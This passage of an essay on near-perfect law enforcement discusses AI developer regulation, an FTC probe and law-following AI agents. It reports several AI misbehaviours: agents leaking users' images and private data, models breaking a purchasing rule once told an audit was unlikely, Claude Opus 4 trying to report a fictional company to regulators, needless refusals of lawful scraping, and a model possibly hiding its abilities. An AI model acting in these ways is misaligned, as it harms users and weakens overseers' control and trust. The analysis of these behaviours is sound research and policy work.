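The **moral growth** argument hardly applies to AI developers. People may need room to break a law before anyone learns that it is mistaken, but a large company can lobby to change it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the industry's lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. Thomas's worry that strict enforcement deepens inequality supports monitoring here, since large companies are among the privileged offenders he thinks are hard to catch.

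Vague rules remain a serious problem. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The framework and the release were both public. The two sides disagreed about what the framework meant, and better detection would not have settled that.

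Full detection could make AI developers' frameworks vaguer. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* allows New York to penalize a company for failing to follow its own framework. Suppose one company promises 200 specific checks before each release and misses 1 per cent of them, while a competitor promises only "appropriate testing". If regulators detect everything, the first company has two violations per release and the competitor has none, so the first company's lawyers will probably advise it to promise less.

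**Excessive penalties** are mostly a concern under EU law. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer under the American laws, but the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, or 3 per cent. American fines could still add up, depending on how officials count violations. If a company repeats one false statement in 40 documents, New York might treat that as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million, or as 40, with a maximum of $118 million. The students who programmed a speed limit had to make a similar choice about how to count violations.

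### Starting with persuasion

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should rarely begin with a fine. They thought that punishing every lapse makes companies that want to comply resentful and more likely to look for ways around the rules, but that dishonest companies take advantage of an agency that only persuades. They therefore recommended a pyramid of responses. An agency starts by talking to the company, then sends a warning, then seeks civil and later criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's license. It moves up the pyramid when a company refuses to cooperate and back down when the company reforms. The threat of severe penalties is meant to make companies more willing to cooperate when the agency first talks to them.

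Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found some support for this in Australian nursing homes. Homes whose managers felt that inspectors trusted them tended to comply better at the next inspection. Inspectors may have trusted the managers who were already trying to improve, so the study does not prove that trust caused the better compliance.

A regulator using the pyramid needs to know about violations but must be free not to punish them. Responsive regulation is therefore incompatible with perfect enforcement, but it works well when every violation is detected and officials choose which ones to punish. This is the regime that looked most dangerous for ordinary people. Full detection could even help with a weakness of responsive regulation that Robert Baldwin and Julia Black pointed out in 2008. Regulators often have too little contact with a company to tell whether it is defiant or merely incompetent,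 and a complete record would make that easier to judge.

Baldwin and Black also doubted that step-by-step escalation suits catastrophic risks, and this is a strong objection for AI. A regulator can start with a friendly letter when a report is late, but it should not do so when a company is about to release a model that could help people make a biological weapon.

The EU has followed the pyramid fairly closely. The Commission said that in the first year it would treat companies as acting in good faith if they had signed its code of practice but not yet fully implemented it. After that year, it gained the power to fine them. The American state laws include the middle of the pyramid but not the top, because developers need no license that a state could revoke.

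Ayres and Braithwaite worried that companies would capture regulators who had this much discretion. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to bring cases themselves. New York does not let these groups bring cases, and it denies them the same information by exempting incident reports from its public records law.

### Would companies stop writing things down?

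More detection should encourage companies to report violations they already know about, for a reason Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell explained in 1994. If a company has a 5 per cent chance of being caught and would then pay $1 million, staying silent costs it $50,000 on average, so it will report itself only if the penalty for doing so is lower than that. If the chance is 95 per cent, staying silent costs $950,000 on average, so the company will report itself even if the penalty for doing so is $900,000. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that American industrial sites were more likely to disclose their own environmental violations if regulators had recently inspected the sites or taken action against them.

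A detector that reads a company's records can find only what employees write down. A safety researcher who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities can report it in writing, mention it to a colleague, or decide not to look into it. If every written admission can lead to a fine, she has a reason to keep her suspicion out of the records. The company might then satisfy its regulator while knowing less about its own models.

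Aviation offers a model for monitoring AI developers. Many American airlines have something close to full detection because the government promised not to punish much of what it reveals. They download detailed data from nearly every flight, which show whenever a crew descended too fast or approached a runway at the wrong speed. Under a 2001 rule, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not use data from approved programs to punish airlines or their employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

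AI regulators could similarly protect honest internal reports and punish companies that conceal incidents. The comparison is imperfect because pilots can die in the crashes they cause, whereas a company can profit from releasing a model that harms other people. A company might also report a deliberate shortcut as an honest mistake. The protection would therefore need the same exception for deliberate acts, and someone outside the company would have to apply it.

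Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force announced in October 2026 that AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them. Andrew Ferguson, one of the force's two chairs, also runs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that is investigating those companies. American aviation, by contrast, sends pilots' confessions to NASA so that they do not go straight to the agency that can punish them.

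### The FTC investigation

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26, the day Anthropic published its plans to sell shares to the public, the agency demanded testimony from its executives. A spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but the agency did not name them.

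The agency has good reasons to investigate. The law lets it act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the companies had disclosed alarming incidents. Deutscher (2026) reports in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* that, by OpenAI's account, its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on other websites at least 53 times. Other agents had downloaded private data from Australia's health statistics agency. If a company advertises its products as safe while its own records show otherwise, consumer protection law is an obvious tool. Ferguson has said that companies should not release AI systems that are not safe. The agency also says it will send demands to more organizations later, and it has to begin with some of them.

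There are also grounds for suspicion about the FTC's motives. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that Ferguson has accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. That complaint is about the companies' politics and has little to do with leaked photographs. Trump attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on social media in September, and he can fire Ferguson at will. *Trump v. Slaughter* confirmed this power after Trump fired another FTC commissioner.

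Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that Anthropic warned investors its views on AI safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action", and that it might face enforcement that similar competitors would not. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that this will happen. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic makes the fear more understandable, but that dispute began with a contract.

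The claim of selective enforcement is so far unproven. OpenAI received the same document demand as Anthropic, and the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. An agency trying to punish one critic would probably not have started with two companies. To show that the agency singled them out, the companies' lawyers would need to know whether Google, Meta or xAI had similar incidents and escaped scrutiny. Criminal defendants had to make the same comparison under *Armstrong*.

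Near-total detection could supply it, but only if someone outside the enforcing agency can see the results. New York's confidential reports would let its officials compare companies, but the companies could not make the same comparison. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Officials in California could then notice if New York kept suing one company for incidents that it forgave in others.

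The FTC's investigation may already discourage candor. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that it also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic hired it to review incidents involving its own agents. The FTC may have a legitimate interest in what METR found. But if hiring an independent investigator gives the government more files to demand, a company's lawyers may prefer not to hire one.

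### Bans on research

Some proposals would monitor scientists as well as companies. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a quantity a university department could afford. It would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient. Including research makes sense because, if algorithms keep improving, a hidden group of chips that is harmless today could eventually train a dangerous model.

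Large training runs are easier to monitor than algorithm research, because they need buildings full of chips, while a researcher can improve an algorithm on a whiteboard. To detect nearly every violation of rules on algorithm research, inspectors would have to know what thousands of people read, wrote and discussed with colleagues. These researchers could raise all the objections to near-total monitoring that a large company cannot, because they are individuals with private lives and careers to lose.

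The line between legal and illegal research would also be hard to draw. A scientist studying why a model makes mistakes might discover how to train it with half the data. She could not have known that her project would produce a banned result, so cautious colleagues might avoid the whole subject, including work that makes AI safer. And if only a few researchers did banned work, most of the people a detector flagged would probably be innocent, as with any rare offense.

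Supporters can answer that superintelligence might kill everyone, so the ban is more like the law against mass murder than a speed limit. If they are right about the danger, we should not wait for someone to break the ban to find out that it was justified. But most of the banned papers would bring such a system only slightly closer, so publishing one is not comparable to planning to destroy a city.

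Governments have also found it hard to suppress ideas. The US government, for example, has had more success controlling plutonium than information about nuclear weapons. In 1979 it obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied largely on public sources and interviews, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

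A narrower treaty could do the same for AI by restricting experiments that use more than a set amount of computing, wherever they take place. Inspectors would monitor computers rather than conversations. They would miss ideas that researchers discussed but never tested, but researchers often need large experiments to find out whether an idea works.

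## Should AI agents be held to every rule?

Laws about training runs and safety tests bind the companies that build AI, but an AI agent can itself break the law during an ordinary errand. Suppose the driver in the invented town asks an agent to find her cheaper car insurance. It copies prices from forty websites, most of which forbid automated copying in their terms of use. She never asked it to break a rule, its developer doesn't know about the copying, and the websites may not notice. Kolt calls such agents de facto subjects of law because their actions either comply with the law or violate it, even though no court can convict them.

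### The proposal for law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that obey the law even when their users tell them not to. The agents would have legal duties but no rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) treats this idea as the proposal's central innovation. O'Keefe and colleagues call the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever doing so helps the user and is unlikely to get them into trouble.

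They care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic law on civil wrongs such as negligence. They are unsure about much of the rest, and do not insist that agents obey "literally every law". They also accept that an agent might sometimes do something it thinks may be illegal.

The case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest for agents that work for governments. A human official who receives an illegal order may refuse it out of conscience or fear of prison, and a would-be dictator needs many such people to cooperate. In one example, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by cutting off the medicine that protects his eyesight. An employee who knowingly helped would risk a lawsuit, but an AI agent willing to break the law for the warden would consider only whether the warden might get caught.

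In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe three branches of the wider research field, called legal alignment. The first aims to make AI systems obey legal rules. The second teaches them lawyers' methods for interpreting vague instructions. The third uses legal relationships, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, as models for how an agent should treat its user. Kolt and colleagues regard obeying the law as a minimum, since a lot of harmful conduct is legal.

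Even that minimum requires a developer to choose which country's law applies, which areas of law count, and whether the agent should read a rule by its wording or its purpose. Suppose a licensed cannabis shop in Colorado asks an agent to do its accounts. State law allows the shop to sell recreational cannabis, but federal law makes this a crime. An agent that followed only state law would do the accounts, but one that also followed federal law might refuse. The shop can stay open because federal prosecutors have mostly left such businesses alone.

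### Do agents obey the law now?

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six leading agents by telling them to copy the front pages of 1,626 popular websites that forbid automated copying, known as scraping. When the instruction did not mention any rules, five of the six almost always copied the page. The sixth, Grok 4.2, refrained from copying 11 per cent of the sites. The researchers also tested the agents on 269 websites without such a ban, to see whether they would refuse needlessly. The table shows how two of the agents responded to other instructions.

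| Instruction to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed a ban | Claude refused where there was no ban | Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed a ban | Gemini refused where there was no ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with the site's rules | 40.1% | 16.4% | 26.8% | 12.6% |
| (Text of the rules supplied) | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.2% | 1.5% |
| Ignore the site's rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

Claude scored best when the researchers told it to ignore the rules, but it then refused almost every request, including the lawful ones. It was probably reacting to the suspicious wording without checking what each site allowed. On a test that counted only violations, it would have appeared almost perfectly obedient.

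Newer models may do better. The 180 human participants obeyed the bans about as rarely as the agents did, and refused needlessly much more often. Imperial and colleagues themselves used an automated program to collect the websites' terms. Many of those terms presumably forbid this, but few people would think the researchers did anything wrong.

Tests in other areas of law also found problems. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents tend to put finishing the task ahead of copyright law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) found that agents did not reliably follow EU law even when the request was innocent, though it tested single actions rather than whole tasks.

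### Obeying from fear

O'Keefe and colleagues relate their two kinds of agent to a distinction in legal philosophy. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what might happen to him if he breaks it. The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart later described people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and for judging other people's. A henchman is like Holmes's bad man, except that it considers the punishment its user might face instead of its own. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents that behave as if they had the attitude Hart described, whether or not a machine can have it.

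Perfect enforcement would make the two kinds of agent behave much alike. If every violation brought a fine larger than the gain, a henchman would have no reason to break the law. The difference matters when punishment is unlikely, as it often is for government officials, whom American law shields from many lawsuits. It would also matter if every violation were detected but officials chose which ones to prosecute, because a henchman working for a friend of the prosecutor would have little to fear.

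Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested what agents do when they learn that punishment is unlikely. They had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant buying printer toner for a company. Its instructions included a state rule that required buying from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

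When the instructions gave the rule without a penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same amount the company would save by breaking the rule. Breaking it would therefore pay on average unless an audit was certain. With this information, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed only 34 per cent of the time and its Gemma 4 31B 48 per cent, while five models still obeyed every time.

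The assistant had instructions to watch costs, which may have encouraged the models to make this calculation. Even so, a small fine seems to have led some of them to treat breaking the law as something they could pay for, as a fine may have done with the parents at the Israeli day-care centers. Neither standard safety tests nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would react this way. A government that buys an agent would therefore have to test how the agent behaves when it thinks nobody will punish a violation.

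### Which reasons for leniency apply to agents?

Most of Thomas's reasons for restraint concern the people the state watches and punishes. As far as anyone knows, an AI agent has no private life to protect and does not feel insulted by strict rules. It also does not need to break a law to grow up or discover what kind of life it wants.

Agents' speed is a reason to treat them more strictly than people. A website may not mind if a thousand visitors each copy a page by hand every day, but an agent that copies a hundred pages a second would copy 8.6 million a day. Kolt and colleagues point out that conduct that is harmless when people do it can become harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A legislature could reasonably forbid agents to do things it tolerates in people.

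Other reasons for leniency still apply, because they concern the rule and not whoever breaks it. Reading a rule literally can defeat its purpose, and many rules are written more broadly than their authors expected them to be enforced. About 86 per cent of the websites in the ScrapeBench sample forbid scraping. If the driver's insurance agent obeyed all such bans, it might find her few prices to compare, even though most insurers would probably welcome her as a customer.

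The same problem is more serious when the agent works for the government. If an immigration agency let software decide whom to arrest, and the software applied the "shall" arrest statutes from *United States v. Texas* literally, it would order arrests on a scale no administration has attempted. An agent built to keep the government within the law could therefore lead to perfect enforcement against everyone else.

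Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) also compares automatic compliance to perfect enforcement and concludes that, for many laws, agents should probably not obey "perfectly".

### A self-driving car in faster traffic

Suppose a self-driving car turns onto the wide road in the invented town, where the limit is 50 and most people drive at 57. If it keeps to 50 for ten kilometres and 600 cars an hour use its lane, about 15 of them will catch up with it and have to overtake or slow down. But a car at 57 has 30 per cent more energy to lose in a crash than a car at 50. Traffic engineers disagree about how much danger comes from speed itself and how much from differences in speed, so it is not obvious which speed is safer for the self-driving car.

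Obeying the limit is therefore a defensible choice here, but where nobody can overtake, one car that keeps to the limit also holds everyone behind it to 50. If one car in twenty did this, the town would have close to full compliance on that road without cameras, fines or a council vote.

Literal obedience makes much less sense in some other situations. If a van breaks down beside a solid centre line, a car that never crosses such a line will wait until someone tows the van away. If an ambulance comes up behind the car at a red light, the car might not edge forward to let it through. Kolt and colleagues mention speeding in a medical emergency, which the public and lawmakers implicitly accept but an agent that obeyed every traffic law would never do.

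Letting the car break the limit raises a different problem, because the manufacturer then makes a choice that drivers otherwise make for themselves. If it programs 100,000 cars to go at 57, it has in effect changed the speed limit for all of them. In 2014 a Google engineer said that the company's self-driving cars could exceed the limit by up to 10 miles an hour to keep pace with traffic, because driving more slowly could be dangerous. Tesla later let some cars roll slowly through stop signs when the junction looked clear, as many human drivers do. American safety regulators objected, and in 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove the feature.

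Self-driving cars also record their own speed, so their makers are already close to near-total detection of the cars' violations. If each of the 100,000 cars committed eleven violations a day, as the driver did, and the town fined the manufacturer $200 for each, the manufacturer would owe $220 million a day, which no council had in mind when it set its fine.

Germany dealt with part of this problem in a 2021 law on autonomous vehicles. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first put itself into a safe state, usually by stopping, and then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve or reject it. This works for a broken-down van, because a person judges the unusual case and the system can record the decision, but it would not work for routine speeding, because the supervisor would have to approve every trip.

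### Rules for agents reach their users

Suppose the driver wants to invite 25 people to a birthday picnic in the town park. The town requires a permit for gatherings of more than 20 people there, but nobody has enforced the rule for years. An agent that obeys every bylaw declines to send the invitations. This is a form of technical prevention, though milder than a car that cannot exceed 50, because she can still send the invitations herself. If people came to rely on agents for most of their letters, bookings and payments, such refusals would be much harder to get around.

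The refusals would not affect everyone equally. Someone with money and technical skill can download a model and remove its restrictions, while most people will use whatever agent comes with their phone. Agents could also learn to treat people differently. The Lawfare report describes a hypothetical agent that has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, and so refuses a man's request that it would grant if a woman made it.

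**Activity records** are a second way rules for agents affect people. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) explains that an agent's final answer cannot show whether the agent checked that it had permission, or whether it looked at more data than it needed. An auditor has to see each step. But a record of those steps also shows what the user asked for, what she told the agent about herself, and which plans she dropped.

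Such a record can even show what she was thinking. Suppose she earns $300 in cash, asks her agent whether she has to declare it, learns that she does, and leaves it off her tax return anyway. The omission alone might look like an honest mistake, but the agent's record would give a prosecutor evidence of intent, which is often the hardest part of a fraud case to prove.

Courts can order companies to hand over such records. In 2025 a judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The users were not parties to the case, and most of them probably never knew that their conversations might be used in it.

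**Agent identifiers** would let people find out what they are dealing with. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest IDs certifying that an agent has passed tests of obedience to the law. Government agents could then refuse to do business with agents without one. Kolt and colleagues also discuss registering AI models and identifying individual systems so that researchers can study how they behave in the real world.

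An identifier for an AI agent could work much like a number plate, which lets the victim of a crash trace the other car. But roadside cameras that read number plates also record where people drive. An ID that lists only the model and the tests it has passed reveals almost nothing about the user. If it also identified the user, and her agent showed it to every website, anyone who collected the IDs could track her across those sites.

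### Agents that report their users

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had tried during a test to alert the US Food and Drug Administration after finding evidence that a fictional drug company was falsifying clinical trial data. The model was acting as an assistant at the company, with access to email and instructions to act boldly in line with its values. The software developer Theo Browne then built a test called SnitchBench, in which models from other companies also tried to report wrongdoing.

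These results depended heavily on the set-up. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues reported in November 2025 that models differed widely in how often they contacted outsiders about apparent wrongdoing. Models were much more likely to contact outsiders when told to act morally, and less likely when given a more complex task or when given more tools and a detailed workflow. An ordinary user who asks for help with a spreadsheet is therefore less likely to be reported than these tests might suggest.

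Developers have since told their models not to do this. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should "basically rule out" reporting people to outsiders without authorization, at least for now. Anthropic accepts that doing so could be right in principle, but thinks that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no system for handling such reports. Claude may still object or refuse to help. OpenAI's published rules, as revised in 2025, tell its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality.

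This is a sensible default, because an agent often sees only part of the situation. The falsified data might belong to a training exercise, or to a whistleblower who is collecting evidence. If agents carried out 100 million tasks a day and wrongly reported the user in one of every 100,000, they would make 1,000 false accusations a day. Users would also stop confiding in their agents, including those who wanted to check whether something was legal before doing it.

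If the fraud in the drug trial were real, patients could die while an agent that knew about it followed the rule and did nothing except refuse to help. A human employee who behaved that way might deserve some of the blame. The rule also protects users only partly, since the company that runs the agent may still refer people to the police after its staff have reviewed their conversations, as OpenAI does.

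### Strict rules or good judgment?

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that an AI system should never break the law to finish its task. They observe that most lawbreaking consists of fraud, theft, bribery and similar acts that benefit one person at others' expense, rather than civil disobedience. Where bribery is common, an agent that adapted to local habits would help to automate it.

Strict agents are also harder to talk out of obeying the law. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiments, many violations came after a manager authorized an exception or an employee complained about a deadline. An agent that can make exceptions for good reasons can also be persuaded by bad reasons that sound good. If millions of people use the same model, a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

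But Kazeev and Phan settle for a standard that is higher than the surrounding society's but short of perfection, because they accept that users will leave an overly strict assistant for a competitor. In their example, the assistant writes a persuasive sales pitch but does not invent a customer's testimonial.

One argument for letting agents use judgment is that the law itself allows exceptions. Many legal systems excuse someone who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm, so an agent that ignored this would get the law wrong. Kolt and colleagues go further and argue that a well-designed agent would not comply with laws that support slavery or genocide. They admit that the answer is less clear for a tax law that unfairly burdens a minority, and that agents that choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law. International human rights might give agents a less arbitrary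 standard than their own opinions, but people also disagree about what those rights require.

Strict enforcement restricts citizens least when the rules limit what the government can do to them. If a government agent refuses to search a critic's records without legal grounds, no citizen loses any freedom. A private person's agent that refuses to help with a picnic because it would break a local bylaw limits that person's freedom and prevents almost no harm. This is a reason to hold government agents to the limits on official power more strictly than private agents are held to local bylaws.

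### Who decides what an agent may overlook?

Users are a poor choice because most would exempt themselves, as one of the student programmers hoped to do. Developers make many of these decisions now, and they know best what their agents can do. But nobody elected them, and they profit when their agents are more useful than a competitor's.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent predict what a court would decide. This would help with vague laws, since courts have the authority to settle what they mean. It would do little for minor violations, because a court would probably find that a driver at 54 in a 50 zone had broken the law. She usually escapes a fine because the police let her go, and predicting the court's decision doesn't account for that leniency. But an agent that relied on predictions about the police would act like a henchman, breaking the law whenever it expected no penalty.

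If AI agents are to have any leeway with clear rules, someone has to grant it openly. For example, a council could let self-driving cars keep pace with traffic up to 57 but require them to slow down near schools. It could not keep this tolerance secret, as Dan-Cohen's theory might recommend, because engineers would have to program it and anyone could watch the cars. Human drivers would soon ask why they could not have the same leeway, and the council would have to give them a reason or change the limit.

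Deciding who should interpret the law for the government's own AI agents is harder. An American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. Requiring its agents to accept them would let a president remove a legal limit by announcing a new reading of it, but allowing the agents to reject them would let software overrule an elected official. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open. They also worry that a single judge could change the behavior of every law-following agent at once, and suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first.

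## Which safeguards could protect the rule of law?

In 2013, cameras in Modesto, California, photographed about 40 cars a day that seemed to have run a red light. Before the city sent any tickets, a police officer named Steve Silva spent a few hours each day reviewing the pictures. He rejected about a fifth of the cases because something blocked the view, he couldn't identify the driver, or the car had barely crossed the line.

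### Deliberate inefficiency

In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) want more systems to work like Modesto's. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that a government that automates one stage should preserve or increase inefficiency in another. They worry about excessive enforcement of laws whose drafters assumed that every penalty would take officials time and money. In their earlier experiment with the 52 programmers, a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in an hour.

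A government can make automated enforcement less efficient by having a person review the camera's evidence before a penalty is issued, as Modesto did. It can also limit by law what the equipment may do, as when police need a court's approval for a wiretap. Or it can let people protect themselves from detection, for example with masks that defeat face recognition.

Suppose the invented town puts cameras at every junction, and they flag 1,000 cars a day for running red lights. If an officer takes three hours to check 40 cases, checking a day's cases would take 75 hours, or the full-time work of nine or ten officers. If the town assigns only one, he will check about 100 and let the other 900 go. Whether a driver gets a ticket will then depend on where her photograph falls in his list.

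The main objection to deliberate inefficiency is that it brings back this kind of luck. Iowa City went further than Modesto, with an ordinance that banned automated traffic enforcement unless an officer was there, saw the violation and issued the ticket on the spot. That requirement gives up most of a camera's benefits, including fairness, because the police chief again decides which streets to watch. Hartzog and colleagues accept that their approach will often preserve police discretion, with its history of racial stereotyping. Letting people protect themselves is also unequal, since it mostly helps those with the skill to do it.

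Having an officer check every flagged case costs the town more, but it preserves human judgment without leaving enforcement to luck. Hartzog and colleagues also favor inefficiency because it spares officials from having to "set principles of forgiveness in stone", but this is a drawback for the rule of law. If the town wants to forgive drivers who barely cross the line, it should publish that tolerance.

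### Filtered dragnets

In 1984 Justice William Brennan asked his Supreme Court colleagues to imagine a device that police could point at any house to learn whether it contained cocaine. He thought such a device would be a serious threat even if it revealed nothing else. In *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, Bambauer (2024) argues that police already have tools like this and should use them more, but only if the law changes at the same time.

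A filtered dragnet, such as Denmark's DNA database, shows the police a person's data only when the data match the details of a crime closely enough to make guilt very likely, and even then shows only the relevant parts. Innocent people may therefore have more privacy than under ordinary detective work, which involves questioning neighbors, stopping cars and searching homes.

Bambauer thinks the danger is that these tools detect crime too well. In her account, Americans live with an unspoken compromise in which criminal codes are broad, sentences are harsh and officials choose freely whom to pursue, but privacy rights keep detection low. If detection became nearly perfect, officials could prosecute almost anyone they chose. Requiring a warrant would not help much, because a close match gives a judge little reason to refuse one.

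She proposes that courts accept filtered dragnets but read the Fourth Amendment as imposing four limits:

1. The state may jail people only for seriously blameworthy conduct that most people never engage in. It could still use fines or warnings for the rest.
2. The punishment must fit the harm. With much better detection, she thinks, sentences for many crimes could fall to weeks or days.
3. Police must search evenhandedly. If they use the tool on every robbery near a rich school, they must also use it near a poor one.
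4. Police must search the widest pool of data available, not just the DNA of people they have arrested before.

Bambauer admits that her proposal is extremely ambitious. She thinks only the Supreme Court could make all the changes at once. Legislators would face a backlash if they shortened sentences first and crime then rose, and people would have good reason to fear better detection if it came before shorter sentences. But the Court has shown little interest in trading shorter sentences for better detection. In *Atwater v. Lago Vista* (2001), it upheld the arrest of a Texas mother over a seat belt offense.

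The Court's latest decision on these tools also rests on privacy, which Bambauer considers the wrong focus. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the building. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the Court ruled 6–3 in the *Chatrie* case that obtaining this data was a search. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

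*Chatrie* also illustrates two practical weaknesses of filtered searches. Google gave the police three names and prosecutors charged one person, so the search filtered less strictly than Bambauer's definition requires. Someone also has to hold the unfiltered records, as Google did with location data on hundreds of millions of people before it moved the records onto users' phones. A later government could remove a filter much faster than it could build such a database.

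### Limits on reuse

Poole council used a broad surveillance law to check a family's address for a school place. Lawmakers can try to prevent such uses by allowing powerful tools only for serious offenses. The federal Wiretap Act lists the crimes for which a judge may approve a wiretap. Bambauer notes that states that regulate searches for a suspect's relatives in DNA databases allow them only for serious crimes such as murder and rape. But such lists tend to grow. Congress has lengthened the wiretap list many times since 1968, and drug crimes are now the most common offense in wiretap applications.

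A related safeguard stops officials from using data collected for one purpose to enforce a different law. In the United States, many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, partly because the law keeps those returns confidential. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share addresses with immigration officers, and by August it had handed over about 47,000. A federal judge blocked the arrangement that November. Sharing the addresses may help enforce immigration law, but it also gives people a reason to stop paying taxes.

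A one-way rule on reusing detection data would work better than a complete ban, which would be hard to defend if a speed camera happened to photograph a kidnapper's car. With a judge's approval, officials could use the data for crimes much graver than the one the detector was built to find, but never for lesser ones. They could still get around this rule by exaggerating, for example by describing a sit-in as a terrorist conspiracy, so the judge would need to see evidence of the graver crime before releasing anything.

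### Choosing cases by lot

Bambauer wants police to investigate every crime that a filtered dragnet could solve. If they can't, she thinks they should at least choose which ones to investigate at random rather than haphazardly. A lottery would give every driver the same chance of being chosen, unlike the chief with two radar guns, who chooses haphazardly.

The invented country could run its lottery so that nobody could secretly rig the draw:

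1. Prosecutors number all the cases in a category and publish a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered an entry.
2. They take the winning numbers of a later national lottery, which they don't control.
3. A public program turns those numbers into a selection of cases.
4. An outside auditor checks the list against the fingerprint and reruns the program.

This still leaves 4.95 million files on people who were not drawn, which an official could use as leverage against them. The state should therefore delete the names soon after the draw but keep anonymous details of each offense and offender. Defense lawyers could still make the comparison that *Armstrong* requires, but the prosecutor could no longer return to the files to charge the minister's other critics.

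Officials could still cheat by keeping a friend's case off the list or by dropping it after the draw. They need some power to drop cases where a charge would be unjust, but they should have to record their reasons.

### Charging criteria that courts can review

A court can make prosecutors explain how they decide whom to charge, as a British case shows. Helping someone to die is a crime in England, but prosecutors rarely charge relatives who act out of compassion. Debbie Purdy, who had multiple sclerosis, wanted to know whether her husband would face charges if he helped her travel to a Swiss clinic. In 2009 the country's highest court ordered the chief prosecutor to publish the factors he would consider, and he did so the next year. Helping someone to die remained a crime, but people could now see how prosecutors decided whether to bring charges.

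AI could help check whether prosecutors follow such criteria. The New Atlantis essay *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, co-written by a former prosecutor, describes a 2021 case in Albuquerque where someone in a car fired shots near a sheriff's deputy. Prosecutors charged aggravated assault rather than attempted murder, because firing a gun does not prove an intent to kill. The indictment included none of that reasoning. The essay proposes that software compare charging decisions with the office's approved policy and flag departures, which prosecutors would have to explain. The software would have to apply written definitions, give the same answer for the same facts, and leave a record that people can check.

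In the United States, a legislature would probably have to give courts the power to review those explanations, since judges now have very little such power. The legislature could also let a defendant see the anonymous data if she shows that the office departed from its criteria without a good reason. Busy prosecutors might follow the policy even where it fits badly, to avoid a flag. Judges should therefore look at patterns across many cases and accept sensible exceptions in individual cases.

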